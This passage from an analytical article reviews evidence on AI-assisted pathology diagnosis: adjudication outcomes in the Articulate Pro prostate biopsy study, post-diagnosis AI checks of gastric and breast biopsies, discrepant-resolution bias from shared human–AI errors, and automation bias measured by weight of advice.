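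The other third concerned the diagnosis. The AI flagged something suspicious in 22 of the 65 cases whose final report was benign or PIN. In 11 other cases it flagged nothing, but the final report was ASAP (nine cases) or cancer (two). Only two of the pathologists' diagnoses changed, both at site B. One went from benign to cancer and the other from benign to ASAP.

Site C completed only 11 cases before giving up on this phase. The detailed data entry and compulsory adjudication took too much time, so the team counted those cases as part of the pilot and moved on to the final phase. Site C had joined the study last and was the smallest of the three, with about 400 prostate biopsies a year against 1,000 at site A and 1,200 at site B. Even before AI, its reports took an average of 303 hours from specimen arrival to sign-out, compared with 163 and 134 hours at the other two.

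A hospital that adopted the adjudication rule without the research paperwork would have an easier time, so site C's experience doesn't prove the rule is unworkable. But Browning and colleagues did not analyse turnaround in this phase, so their results don't show how long patients at sites A and B waited for adjudication.

### Did the AI supply the new grade?

Nineteen of the 21 changed reports received a new Grade Group. For each one, the paper lists the pathologist's original grade, the AI's grade, the second opinion and the final grade. Twelve grades rose and seven fell. Sorting them by where the final grade landed relative to the AI's gives this result:

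| Final grade | Cases | Example: original, AI, final |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 9 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Between the original and the AI's | 4 | 2, 5, 3 |
| Beyond the AI's, in the same direction | 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Opposite direction from the AI's | 2 | 3, 4, 2 |
| Changed although the AI agreed with the original | 1 | 4, 4, 3 |

In ten of the 19 cases, the hospital issued a grade that neither the original pathologist nor the AI had given, although the AI may have started the process that led to the change. The second opinion predicts the final grade much better, matching it in 18 of the 19 cases. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the list includes only reports that changed, and a report was unlikely to change unless the colleague favoured a change. In the remaining case, the pathologist first chose Grade Group 5, the AI and the colleague both chose 4, and the final report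 gave 3. The person signing the report evidently had the authority to depart from both the AI and the colleague.

The list also leaves out the disagreements in which the original grade survived. The protocol sent about 92 grading disagreements to adjudication. The original grade stood in about 75 of them, and 17 ended in a new grade, which was the AI's in nine cases. The AI's grade therefore prevailed about one time in ten, far less often than it would have if the colleagues giving second opinions had deferred to the software.

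Still, the AI's grade was not irrelevant to what happened. In 18 of the 19 changed cases it differed from the original, and so pointed up or down:

| | Final grade rose | Final grade fell |
|---|---|---|
| AI's grade higher than the original | 12 | 2 |
| AI's grade lower than the original | 0 | 4 |

The final grade moved in the AI's direction in 16 of the 18. Suppose the AI had merely prompted another look, and its direction had no connection with the result. The probability that all four cases with a lower AI grade would then fall among the six downgrades is:

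C(6,4) / C(18,4) = 15 / 3,060 ≈ 0.5%

The original grade explains part of this pattern, since all four tumours that started in Grade Group 2 went up. Among the 13 that started in Grade Group 3, the same calculation gives 3.5%, so the pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The connection may have arisen because the colleague could see the AI's grade and leaned towards it. Or the colleague and the software may have responded to the same features of the tumour, in which case a colleague who had not seen the AI's grade would have moved the same way. The data fit both explanations, and telling them apart would have required an adjudicator who could not see the AI's output.

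Two of the changes were in cases that did not meet the protocol's triggers for adjudication. The case with an original grade of 5 and an AI grade of 4 fell under the exemption for those groups. In the other, the pathologist and the AI agreed on Grade Group 4, but the second opinion and the final report were Grade Group 3. Both cases presumably reached a colleague because the pathologist chose to ask. If so, voluntary adjudication changed 2 reports out of 16, a similar rate to the 19 out of 142 changed by compulsory adjudication. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the pathologist's own doubts were about as good a reason for a second look as the AI's disagreement.

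### What the Discrepancy Boards judged

Sites A and B each convened a Discrepancy Board, made up of a pathologist with a urologist, an oncologist or both. The boards compared the report that the reporting pathologist had meant to issue with the one that was issued, and judged whether the difference could have altered the patient's management, but they did not decide which diagnosis was correct.

They answered yes for five men:

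- One man's cancer went from Grade Group 3 to 2. His doctors could then offer active surveillance, but he chose radical treatment.
- A second man's went from Grade Group 2 to 3. His doctors did not offer surveillance, and he had his prostate removed.
- A third man's went from Grade Group 3 to 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting, a less intensive approach than active surveillance. He received hormones and radiotherapy.
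- A man with an intended benign report turned out to have Grade Group 1 cancer and went on to active surveillance.
- Another man's benign report became ASAP. He continued with PSA monitoring, with a lower threshold for a repeat biopsy.

So the 1.3% includes all men whose options might have changed, whether or not their treatment did. The man who turned down surveillance may well have received the treatment he would have had anyway.

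The boards also gave different answers for identical changes of grade. The change mattered for one of the five men who moved from Grade Group 3 to 2, one of the four who moved from 2 to 3, and one of the six who moved from 3 to 4. Other facts about the patient often determined the treatment. For example, one man whose grade rose from 2 to 3 had a positive bone scan and received hormones. This is a good argument for having clinicians judge the consequences of a disagreement, because a rule based on grades alone would not have distinguished between men with the same change of grade.

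None of the 19 grade changes crossed the boundary between Grade Group 1 and the higher groups, so the study provides little evidence about how adjudication would work at that boundary.

A board's answer is also a guess, because its members had to imagine what they and their colleagues would have offered patients based on a report that was never issued. They were judging local practice at two hospitals, and Browning and colleagues list three co-authors as having held the meetings. A hospital with different practices might count three such cases, or eight.

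### The stain that waited for the AI

In the study's one change from benign to cancer, the pathologist had seen the tiny area and thought it was probably benign, but had considered ordering IHC to make sure. The pathologist knew the AI's output was still to come and expected it to flag the area, which would support the request, so they locked the case as benign without the stain. The AI did flag the area, and the hospital then stained the tissue for p63, a basal-cell marker, and AMACR, a protein that prostate cancers often produce in excess. The final diagnosis was Grade Group 1 cancer.

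Adjudication changed only one case to cancer, which the AI had flagged and a pathologist had called benign. The pathologist had found the area unaided and, as Browning and colleagues acknowledge, would have requested IHC if there had been no AI to wait for. The correct diagnosis would probably have followed. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* describes the technology as "identifying areas suspected of being cancerous that were difficult to spot", but that description does not fit this case.

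If the stain would have been done anyway, the number of men whose management might have changed because of the AI drops from five to four. The protocol told pathologists to finish all their extra work before locking the diagnosis, so that the locked version would represent what they would have done alone. This pathologist left some of that work for later. More generally, a diagnosis locked when the pathologist knows a second check is coming is not the same as an unassisted one. Comparing it with the AI-assisted diagnosis may credit the AI with corrections that the pathologist had only postponed.

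Anticipation may also have made some pathologists more cautious. At site A, ASAP made up 9.2% of diagnoses in this phase, up from about 6% before AI. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have been "over-thinking the case" so that the AI would not find something they had missed, although the rise could be random.

### What another look might have found without AI

The study had no group of cases that received a second look without a prompt from the AI. This is its biggest weakness as a test of whether the AI improved diagnosis, because a second pathologist changes the prostate grade fairly often even without AI.

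*Reassessment of Prostate Biopsy Specimens for Patients Referred for Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* gives one indication of how often a second reading changes a grade without AI. When 125 Dutch men moved to a second hospital for surgery, pathologists there reread their biopsies. They confirmed the original Grade Group in 79.7%, raised it in almost 14% and lowered it in 6.5%. At that rate, a second reading would change the grade in about 32 of the 158 English cases, whereas the English hospitals changed 21. Upgrades outnumbered downgrades in both countries, so the excess of upgrades in England isn't a sign of the AI's influence.

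Other studies report larger effects. The review *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* cites one in which specialists disagreed with 44% of the Gleason scores they reviewed, enough to change management for 10% of the patients at the time.

These comparisons are rough, because reviewers at another hospital have less reason to defer to the first pathologist than a colleague at the same hospital does, and because some of the English adjudications concerned benign cases with no grade to change. They don't show that the AI contributed nothing, but a second look alone could plausibly have produced as many changes as the study found.

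Much the same is true of missed cancers. *Errors in prostate core biopsy diagnosis in an era of specialisation* describes eight specialists who reported 2,600 biopsies over three years. A colleague double-reported each new cancer, and every biopsy was reviewed for the multidisciplinary meeting. Human review found a false-negative rate of 1.8%, apparently as a share of negative biopsies. In Articulate Pro, the diagnosis changed in two of the 67 cases (3%) that pathologists first called benign or PIN, including the case with the postponed stain. Two cases are too few to show that the AI found more than people would have.

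Site B routinely uses double reporting, so some of the nine changes there might have happened without the AI.

The hospitals could have included a control by sending colleagues a random selection of agreed cases along with the disputed ones. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, an earlier retrospective test of Paige Prostate, used a similar control. Its reviewers received the disputed images mixed with 30 randomly chosen ones, so they could not assume every image was contentious. One of the 30 was too blurred to read. For three of the other 29, at least one reviewer differed from the final diagnosis, which gives some idea of how often experts disagree when any case is reviewed again. In a live service, this control would delay reports for men whose diagnosis nobody had questioned, although a hospital could limit the delay by choosing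 a small sample.

### The adjudicators, the readers and the manufacturer

The second pathologist could see both the first diagnosis and the AI's grade, which probably influenced the results in opposite directions. Knowing the first diagnosis would help to explain why about 75 of 92 disputed grades stood, while knowing the AI's grade could have drawn other opinions towards the AI. Because both were visible, the size of either effect is unknown. The unblinded design reasonably reflects how hospitals would use the tool, but its results are weak evidence that the final answers were correct.

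To avoid delaying reports, the hospitals did not use an expert panel, so there was no independent answer to check the changes against. Browning and colleagues measured the AI's accuracy against the final report, which the AI had already had a chance to influence. If the AI and the pathologist made the same mistake, the calculation would usually score the AI as correct. Browning and colleagues estimate that similar use across the United Kingdom would produce 3,000 to 5,000 "optimised" reports a year. The study supports the claim that thousands of reports would change. Most of the changes would probably be improvements, since a second specialist usually endorsed them, but this is unproven.

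All the readers were specialists in urological pathology at teaching hospitals, and Browning and colleagues describe them as a self-selected group with an interest in AI. Most prostate biopsies in the country go to non-specialists. Browning and colleagues argue that AI would probably change more diagnoses among non-specialists, since earlier studies found larger gains in accuracy among generalists. But adjudication might work less well at a general hospital, which may have no specialist to give the further opinion. If its pathologists disagree with the AI more often, it will also need more opinions from fewer qualified people.

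Paige, which developed the tool, was the industrial partner in the funding application. Two of the paper's authors worked for the company. One of them, Margaret Horton, helped design the study, obtain the funding and write the paper, and the ISRCTN registry lists her as the study's scientific contact. The registry received the entry on 1 July 2022, about two months after the date the entry gives for enrolling the first patient. Browning and colleagues declare that the company did not carry out or influence the statistical analysis and that the funding came from the government. MedTech Spectrum's *Tempus Highlights AI's Role in Improving Prostate Biopsy Reporting Accuracy* reports that Tempus, which now sells the Paige tools, has since promoted the findings.

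The adjudication rules don't seem designed to make the product look good. They required pathologists to investigate cases where the AI had flagged nothing, which exposed its misses. The paper also includes the cases where the second opinion went against the AI. Commercial interest is a greater concern in how people describe the results, especially when they call every changed report an improvement.

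The lack of a control may have more to do with the type of study. According to the University of Oxford's *Governance* page, the university classed the project as an evaluation of clinical care, not as research or a clinical trial, because the software was already on the market and part of usual care. Such evaluations generally involve observing a service as it runs, so randomly assigning some patients to an extra review would have been harder to fit in.

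### Other ways to choose cases for a second opinion

Few hospitals have published a full procedure for settling disagreements with AI before sign-out, so the most useful comparison is with double reading by people. *Improved quality of patient care through routine second review of histopathology specimens* (Kuijpers, Burger and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch laboratory where a second pathologist reads every specimen due for discussion at a multidisciplinary meeting. The laboratory then signs out a consensus diagnosis based on both readings.

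| Procedure | What triggers a further step | What can close the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Articulate Pro, second-read phase | A defined disagreement with the AI | IHC or a further opinion |
| Plan described by ISRCTN | A diagnosis changed because of the AI | Extra tests and review |
| Galen Second Read | An alert on a case called benign | One pathologist's decision to reject it |
| Double reading in Kuijpers and colleagues | A forthcoming multidisciplinary meeting | Consensus between pathologists |

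The Dutch laboratory double-read 6,796 specimens from all parts of the body in 2013, about 8% of its workload. The consensus diagnosis differed from the original in 230 of them (3.4%), including 60 major differences (0.9%). Urological specimens had more differences than other kinds, and the most common problem was Gleason grading of prostate biopsies.

Per case reviewed, the English hospitals changed about four times as many reports. The Dutch figure includes many specimens whose diagnoses are easier to agree on than a prostate grade, so the difference does not show that an AI's disagreement identifies errors four times as well as a meeting list. A fair test would apply both methods to the same prostate biopsies and count the changes that an independent panel endorsed.

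The two methods also miss different things. Kuijpers and colleagues point out that double-reading every case would greatly increase costs, so their laboratory restricts it to patients whose treatment is about to be discussed. Within that group, a second pathologist reads every case. With an AI trigger, a second pathologist reads a case only if the software and the first pathologist differ, or if the first pathologist has doubts. In Articulate Pro, 228 of the 386 cases had no adjudication, and nobody knows how many of those grades a second pathologist would have changed. The man whose pathologist and AI both gave Grade Group 4 would also have had no adjudication if the pathologist had not asked for another opinion.

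## Checking reports after diagnosis and the bias it can introduce

In the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists opened the AI's output for every case. A laboratory can spare them that work by running the software on cases they have already diagnosed and returning only those where its result differs from the diagnosis. The AI then can't influence the first diagnosis, and most cases need no further attention.

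Checking reports with an AI tool after diagnosis is an easy way to look for missed cancers but a poor way to measure accuracy. The published evaluations have used the same results for both purposes.

### Stomach biopsies in Wales

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the use of AI to check completed reports at three NHS health boards. Pathologists reported stomach biopsies on screen without AI between March and June 2025, and Ibex's gastric software then analysed the slides. If the AI result matched the report, the original diagnosis became the reference standard. If not, at least two expert pathologists discussed the case in an unblinded review, with immunohistochemistry where appropriate, and settled on a final diagnosis.

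The evaluation covered 848 cases and excluded 134 others that contained no eligible stomach tissue. The main targets were cancer (which here included high-grade dysplasia and high-grade lymphoma) and intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer.

| | Cancer | Intestinal metaplasia |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the pathologist and flagged by the AI | 39 | 86 |
| Flagged by the AI only, then confirmed | 1 | 7 |
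| Reported by the pathologist only | 0 | 5 |
| False alerts | 23 | 11 |

The check found eight lesions that the pathologists had missed. It also produced at least one false alert in 39 cases (4.6%). Of the 24 cancer alerts that contradicted the pathologist's report, one was correct.

Galen raised false alarms on 53% of benign prostate cases in Ibex's own test, far more often than in Wales. One likely reason for the difference is that the Welsh health boards supplied 150 separate cases for setting the alert thresholds before the evaluation began.

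The missed cancer was in a biopsy on the routine track, where reports typically took 14 to 26 working days, depending on the health board. A pathologist signed it out as a benign gastric ulcer. The AI then gave the tissue a high probability of malignancy, and the site's clinical lead re-examined the case. The laboratory stained the tissue for cytokeratins, which are proteins found in epithelial cells, the cells that give rise to adenocarcinomas. The stain showed epithelial cells infiltrating the tissue. The diagnosis was changed to gastric adenocarcinoma, and the patient moved straight to cancer care.

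The stain makes this correction convincing. The evidence for the seven cases of metaplasia is weaker, because Aslam and colleagues describe only an unblinded second look by pathologists. The check came after sign-out, so the cancer patient may already have heard that the ulcer was benign. Aslam and colleagues do not report how long the correction took. Six of the paper's 13 authors worked for Ibex.

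### Earlier checks in Israel

Maccabi Healthcare Services, a large Israeli provider, was an early user of this approach. In a conference poster on a prostate tool, Laifenfeld reported that the software had flagged small, low-grade cancers that pathologists had missed in old biopsies from two Maccabi patients. Two years after those biopsies, doctors had diagnosed higher-grade cancer in both men and removed their prostates. When Maccabi began using it on new cases, the tool flagged a low-grade cancer that a pathologist had called benign.

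A breast biopsy tool followed in December 2019. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on 5,954 cases from March 2020 to June 2021. Maccabi set the threshold to flag roughly the most suspicious 5% of the relevant slides, and pathologists re-examined the marked areas, which added about 1% to their working time. Three-quarters of the alerts led to no change in the diagnosis, and the rest led to extra sections or stains.

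Sandbank and colleagues describe four amended reports but don't give the total number. In one, a pathologist had diagnosed a 30-year-old woman with high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancer cells remain inside the milk ducts, and suspected slight invasion. After an alert, the pathologist found several areas of invasive cancer. These areas tested strongly positive for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target, so the correction mattered for her treatment.

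Sandbank and colleagues argue that letting the AI pick slides for review is more productive than picking them at random. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A random sample would also have included slides on which the AI and the pathologist agreed, which the Maccabi check excluded.

### What happens when agreement counts as correct

Makers of diagnostic tests faced this problem long before AI reached pathology. Investigators would compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, recheck only the disagreements, and treat the corrected results as the truth. The FDA called this "discrepant resolution" and advised against it in its 2007 guidance.

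Its example involves 220 people who take both tests. The tests agree for 211 of them, but both are wrong for seven of those. Investigators who recheck only the nine disagreements miss these seven errors. Their corrected table shows the new test detecting 45 of 46 people with the condition (97.8%), when it actually detects 44 of 51 (86.3%).

If investigators recheck only the cases where the AI tool and the pathologist disagreed, apparent agreement can only rise or stay the same. The FDA points out that it would improve even if investigators settled each disagreement by tossing a coin.

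The size of the error depends on how often the pathologist and the AI make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 slides, 200 contain cancer. The pathologist misses 20 of the cancers and the AI misses 10, so their true sensitivities are 90% and 95%. For simplicity, neither calls a benign slide cancer, and every recheck is correct.

If the misses are independent, the expected number of cancers that both miss is:

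200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1

Now suppose the misses are correlated, because the pathologist and the AI tend to miss the same faint or tiny tumours. The pathologist still misses 20 slides and the AI 10, but eight of those slides are missed by both.

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the cancer | 171 | 178 |
| Only the AI finds it | 19 | 12 |
| Only the pathologist finds it | 9 | 2 |
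| Both miss it | 1 | 8 |
| Disagreements to recheck | 28 | 14 |
| Cancers known after rechecking | 199 | 192 |
| Pathologist's apparent sensitivity | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| AI's apparent sensitivity | 95.5% | 99.0% |

When the pathologist and the AI miss cancers independently, the check recovers 19 of the pathologist's 20 missed cancers, and the apparent sensitivities are nearly right. When their misses are correlated, it recovers only 12, yet the laboratory's figures look better because there are half as many disagreements and both the pathologist and the AI seem more accurate. If the pathologist also missed all ten cancers that the AI missed, the AI's apparent sensitivity would be 100%.

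Shared false alarms have a similar effect. If the pathologist and the AI both mistake a benign slide for cancer, the laboratory records it as a cancer that both found, and the patient may have unnecessary treatment.

Aslam and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for cancer in Wales. They accepted a diagnosis as correct when the AI and the pathologist agreed, so this figure means that the AI flagged every cancer found by pathologists or through its own alerts. Another 785 cases had neither a final diagnosis of cancer nor a cancer alert. If two of these contained a cancer that both the pathologist and the AI had missed, the AI would have flagged 40 of 42 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%.

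The metaplasia results allow a rough estimate of how many lesions both the AI and the pathologists missed. If their misses were independent, the AI would miss the same proportion of lesions whether or not the pathologists had found them. The AI flagged 86 of the lesions the pathologists reported and missed five. It also flagged seven that the pathologists missed, so the expected number missed by both is 7 × 5 / 86, or about 0.4. That is reassuring only if the misses were independent, and the Welsh data can't show whether they were.

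### Do people and software miss the same cancers?

AI tools and pathologists are likely to make some of the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a classic software experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, even for systems built in different ways. The paper also cites research on mammograms in which lesions that radiologists found difficult were difficult for AI too.

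*An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* gives a small example from tissue. At Yale, Paige Prostate missed cancer in five readable images. Two experts then read the same images without knowing the AI's label or the original diagnosis, and both missed the cancer in two of them. One of these tumours measured 1 mm and was easier to see in deeper sections. The other measured 0.5 mm and was of a "foamy gland" type that can look benign. Neither expert called any of six randomly chosen cancers benign.

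These numbers are far too small to give a rate, but they suggest that the AI's misses were also harder than average for people. The study could identify the two shared misses only because the original pathologists had examined more sections of each core and used IHC when needed. If the AI had been compared only with those two experts reading single images, both cancers would have counted as benign.

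### Rechecking some of the agreements

According to the FDA, there is no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by rechecking only the cases on which the two results disagree. Investigators must also apply the reference standard to at least some of the cases on which the results agree. If they choose those cases at random, they can use the errors they find to estimate how many there are among all the cases of agreement.

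In the correlated example above, the pathologist and the AI agree that 808 slides are benign, and eight of those contain cancer. A random sample of 100 would include one of the eight on average. A laboratory that found one would multiply by 8.08 and estimate, correctly, that the pathologist and the AI had both missed about eight cancers. But the sample would have a 35% chance of containing none, and the laboratory might then conclude that shared misses weren't a problem.

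Two 2021 studies of Paige Prostate included undisputed biopsies in their reviews, for different purposes. The Yale team mixed 30 random images with the 80 disputed ones to protect the blinded experts' judgement from bias. The team did not use those 30 images to estimate how many of the 1,796 undisputed diagnoses were wrong, and 30 would have been too few for that.

In Brazil, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues looked for shared errors more directly in *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (2021). They compared the AI with the consensus of two pathologists at 579 biopsy sites from 100 men. The AI and the pathologists disagreed at 42 sites, and the laboratory cut and stained extra sections from each. The AI had flagged 39 of these sites as suspicious, while the pathologists had called them benign. Of those 39, 11 contained cancer or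 a lesion that needed follow-up, 27 were benign, and one disagreement came from a transcription error.

Another pathologist then reread 100 sites on which the AI and the consensus agreed, but the article does not give a separate result for them. The laboratory also stained 113 randomly selected slides, from 20 men, on which the AI, the consensus and the hospital's original pathologist all agreed. The stains confirmed every diagnosis.

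This is better evidence than the Welsh evaluation has, but it doesn't rule out a fair number of shared errors. When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 113 slides, that is 2.7%. If that rate applied to the 537 sites without a disagreement, about 14 diagnoses could be wrong, more than the 11 lesions found through the AI's flags. The real uncertainty is greater, because slides from the same man are not independent. Slides on which the AI, the consensus and the original pathologist all agree are also probably easier than slides on which an AI and one pathologist agree.

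A laboratory could combine the two approaches by giving blinded experts disputed slides mixed with a much larger random sample of agreed ones. Amoei and colleagues propose going further and checking every case in an audit against a reference standard chosen beforehand. Their proposal concerns language models that advise clinicians, but the method would suit pathology too. The clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, and the auditors count how often only the clinician, only the model, or both were wrong.

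Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the auditors find 1.5%, about twice as many. The researchers suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors. Proving that a tool meets this standard takes many cases. At these error rates, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

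Auditors also need to calculate the expected overlap separately for cancerous and benign slides. In the example of independent misses above, the pathologist is wrong on 2% of all 1,000 slides and the AI on 1%. Multiplying those rates gives 0.2 expected shared errors, but the correct figure is 1. The misses would look strongly correlated only because they all occur on cancer slides. Amoei and colleagues recommend reporting results by case mix, which would avoid this problem if the groups separated cancerous from benign slides.

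### When the AI has influenced the reference standard

Even rechecking every case can give misleading results if the AI influences the reviewers. At Yale, the AI flagged 16 readable cores as suspicious, but neither blinded expert agreed. When the experts looked at the same images again with the AI's highlighting, at least one of them called the tissue atypical in six of the 16. The study reclassified those six as agreements, which raised the AI's positive predictive value from 96.6% to 97.9%.

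The highlighting may have helped the experts notice abnormal glands they had overlooked, since most of the flagged areas were smaller than 0.2 mm, or it may have made them more willing to call doubtful glands atypical. The images had not changed, and nobody had a stain or a later biopsy to show which reading was right, so the figure from the blinded review is the safer measure of the AI's accuracy.

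The experts in Wales were also unblinded, so the same influence could have affected the cases they settled by opinion. Da Silva and colleagues relied on extra sections and stains, which leave less room for suggestion, but they acknowledge that the AI's flags prompted the tests that defined the correct diagnosis.

The breast tool's reported accuracy in routine use has a similar weakness. Sandbank and colleagues report a sensitivity of 98.1% for invasive cancer, measured against the sign-out reports, which pathologists could amend after an alert. An amended report counted in the AI's favor whether the alert had led to a correct diagnosis or persuaded a pathologist to accept a doubtful one. In the second case, the original pathologist also appeared to have made an error. Long-term monitoring against final reports would have the same weakness.

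Researchers can also use an AI-assisted reading to assess the original pathologist's report. In the Norwegian study *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* (2025), Andreassen, Mortensen and colleagues had a senior pathologist read 99 biopsies with help from a tool called EagleEye, and used this reading as one standard for assessing the original reports. The senior pathologist had earlier helped label the tool's training images, though these included none of the 99 slides. Andreassen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison circular, and present it as a search for additional abnormal cases, not as a measure of the original pathologists' accuracy.

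The same pathologist also read every slide without AI, once under a microscope and once on screen, with at least four weeks between sessions. Using either reading as the reference standard would keep the AI from influencing it, though the standard would still be one expert's opinion of a single slide. When no established reference standard exists, the FDA recommends that an expert panel construct one independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. A hospital that checks completed reports can't do this for every patient, but it can give a random sample of cases to a panel that sees neither the AI's output nor the original report.

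## When pathologists accept wrong AI advice

Researchers can judge the AI's advice against the diagnosis of a panel that can't see the AI's output. To find out whether wrong advice misled a pathologist, they also need to know what the pathologist would have diagnosed without it. Hospitals rarely have both diagnoses. Articulate Pro, for example, kept the pathologists' first diagnoses but had no independent panel to judge the changes to them.

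In experiments, researchers choose slides with an established reference standard, ask pathologists to read them with and without AI, and count how often a correct judgement becomes a wrong one after wrong advice, which is called a negative consultation. Researchers have found negative consultations in every tissue experiment where they looked for them, but the measured rate depends heavily on which readings they use as the denominator.

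### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a pathologist accepts a wrong output, for example by reporting cancer because the software flagged benign glands. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which the pathologist misses something because the software didn't flag it.

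Errors of commission and omission differ in what the software displayed, not in the harm to the patient. If a tool labels a cancer as a precancerous lesion and the pathologist accepts the label, that is an error of commission, even though the cancer goes undiagnosed.

Anchoring is people's tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how even an irrelevant number could pull people's later estimates towards it. An AI estimate can anchor even a pathologist who doesn't trust the software. A pathologist who was ready to say 40% may see an AI estimate of 60%, think it too high, and still settle on 50%.

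Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If the AI makes the same mistake as the pathologist, its advice can make the mistake harder to correct. Researchers call this false confirmation. It doesn't count as a negative consultation, because the pathologist was already wrong before seeing the advice.

When a pathologist changes an answer after seeing wrong AI advice, it is hard to tell in practice whether the cause was misplaced trust, anchoring or a second look that would have changed the answer even without the AI, because experiments record only which answers changed.

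### Measuring how far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the influence of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Tumour cell percentage is a good example. Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the share is too low, the test may miss a mutation. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25%. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%:

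(30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

The pathologist has moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, a weight of 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely, and a negative weight means the pathologist moved away from it.

If the true figure is 20%, this is also a negative consultation, because the pathologist correctly placed the sample below the 25% threshold and then moved it above. A final estimate of 24% would not count, because it is still below the threshold. Moving from a correct 50% to a wrong AI estimate of 90% would not count either, because both are above the threshold, even though the weight would be 1 and the error 40 points.

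A pathologist can give AI advice a high weight without being biased. If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either estimate alone, so the ideal weight is 0.5. People usually give other people's advice a weight of about 0.3.

### Twenty-eight experts and 20 images

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz et al., 2024) reported the first results of an experiment on this task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) analysed the same data more fully.

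The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician pathology staff member, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer. Two weeks later they estimated the same patches again with an AI's estimate on the screen. They could also see the AI's examples of typical tumour and non-tumour cells and switch on coloured dots marking the cells it had detected.

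The AI was a working model, so its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. Half of the patches in each round had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

The estimates were closer to the truth with AI:

| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
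|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.55 | 11.74 |
| Countdown | 15.29 | 12.23 |

The overall improvement was statistically significant, but everyone worked first without AI and then with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Rosbach and colleagues then checked which estimates fell on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. The 28 participants made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of these, they switched from their original side of the threshold to the AI's. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The 38 switches to the wrong side, called negative consultations, are 6.8% of the 560 estimates, which they round to 7%. They note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

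This 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including the many for which the AI was on the right side, so it is not the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice. Calculating that chance requires the number of estimates for which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, which neither paper reports. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 patches. The participants would then have received wrong advice 112 times, and 38 out of 112 is 34%. The share would be higher if some of the participants' initial estimates for those patches had also been wrong.

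When participants crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right, yet their average error fell. This is possible because the average includes every patch, even those far from the threshold. The crossings would matter more to a laboratory deciding whether to sequence a sample. The 67 cases don't show whether the AI made those decisions better or worse overall, because they exclude anyone who crossed the threshold against its advice.

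#### How much weight the AI received

Across all 560 estimates, a statistical model gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. The quality of the advice made a difference:

| | Weight of the AI's figure | Weight of own first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the truth than the participant | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| AI further from the truth than the participant | 0.30 | 0.64 |

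Participants relied much less on poor advice, but it still appears to have influenced them. Rosbach and colleagues treat this influence as evidence of anchoring.

Some of the AI's apparent influence probably comes from changes participants would have made without seeing its output. Suppose the true figure is 30%, and a participant would estimate 20% in the first round and 26% in the second without any advice. If an accurate AI gives 30%, it will seem to have pulled the estimate upwards, even though the participant would have made a better second guess anyway. For the same reason, some of the 38 negative consultations may be ordinary changes of mind near the threshold. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much estimates vary without advice.

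Rosbach and colleagues also used a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The variant gives the same result as the original formula if the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, but it ignores whether the pathologist moved towards the advice or away from it. If the pathologist with a first estimate of 20% and advice of 40% moved down to 10%, the original formula would give −0.5. The variant gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if the pathologist had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. Random variation between rounds therefore counts as reliance, so the reported average of 0.51 is probably too high.

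#### Time pressure, experience and confidence

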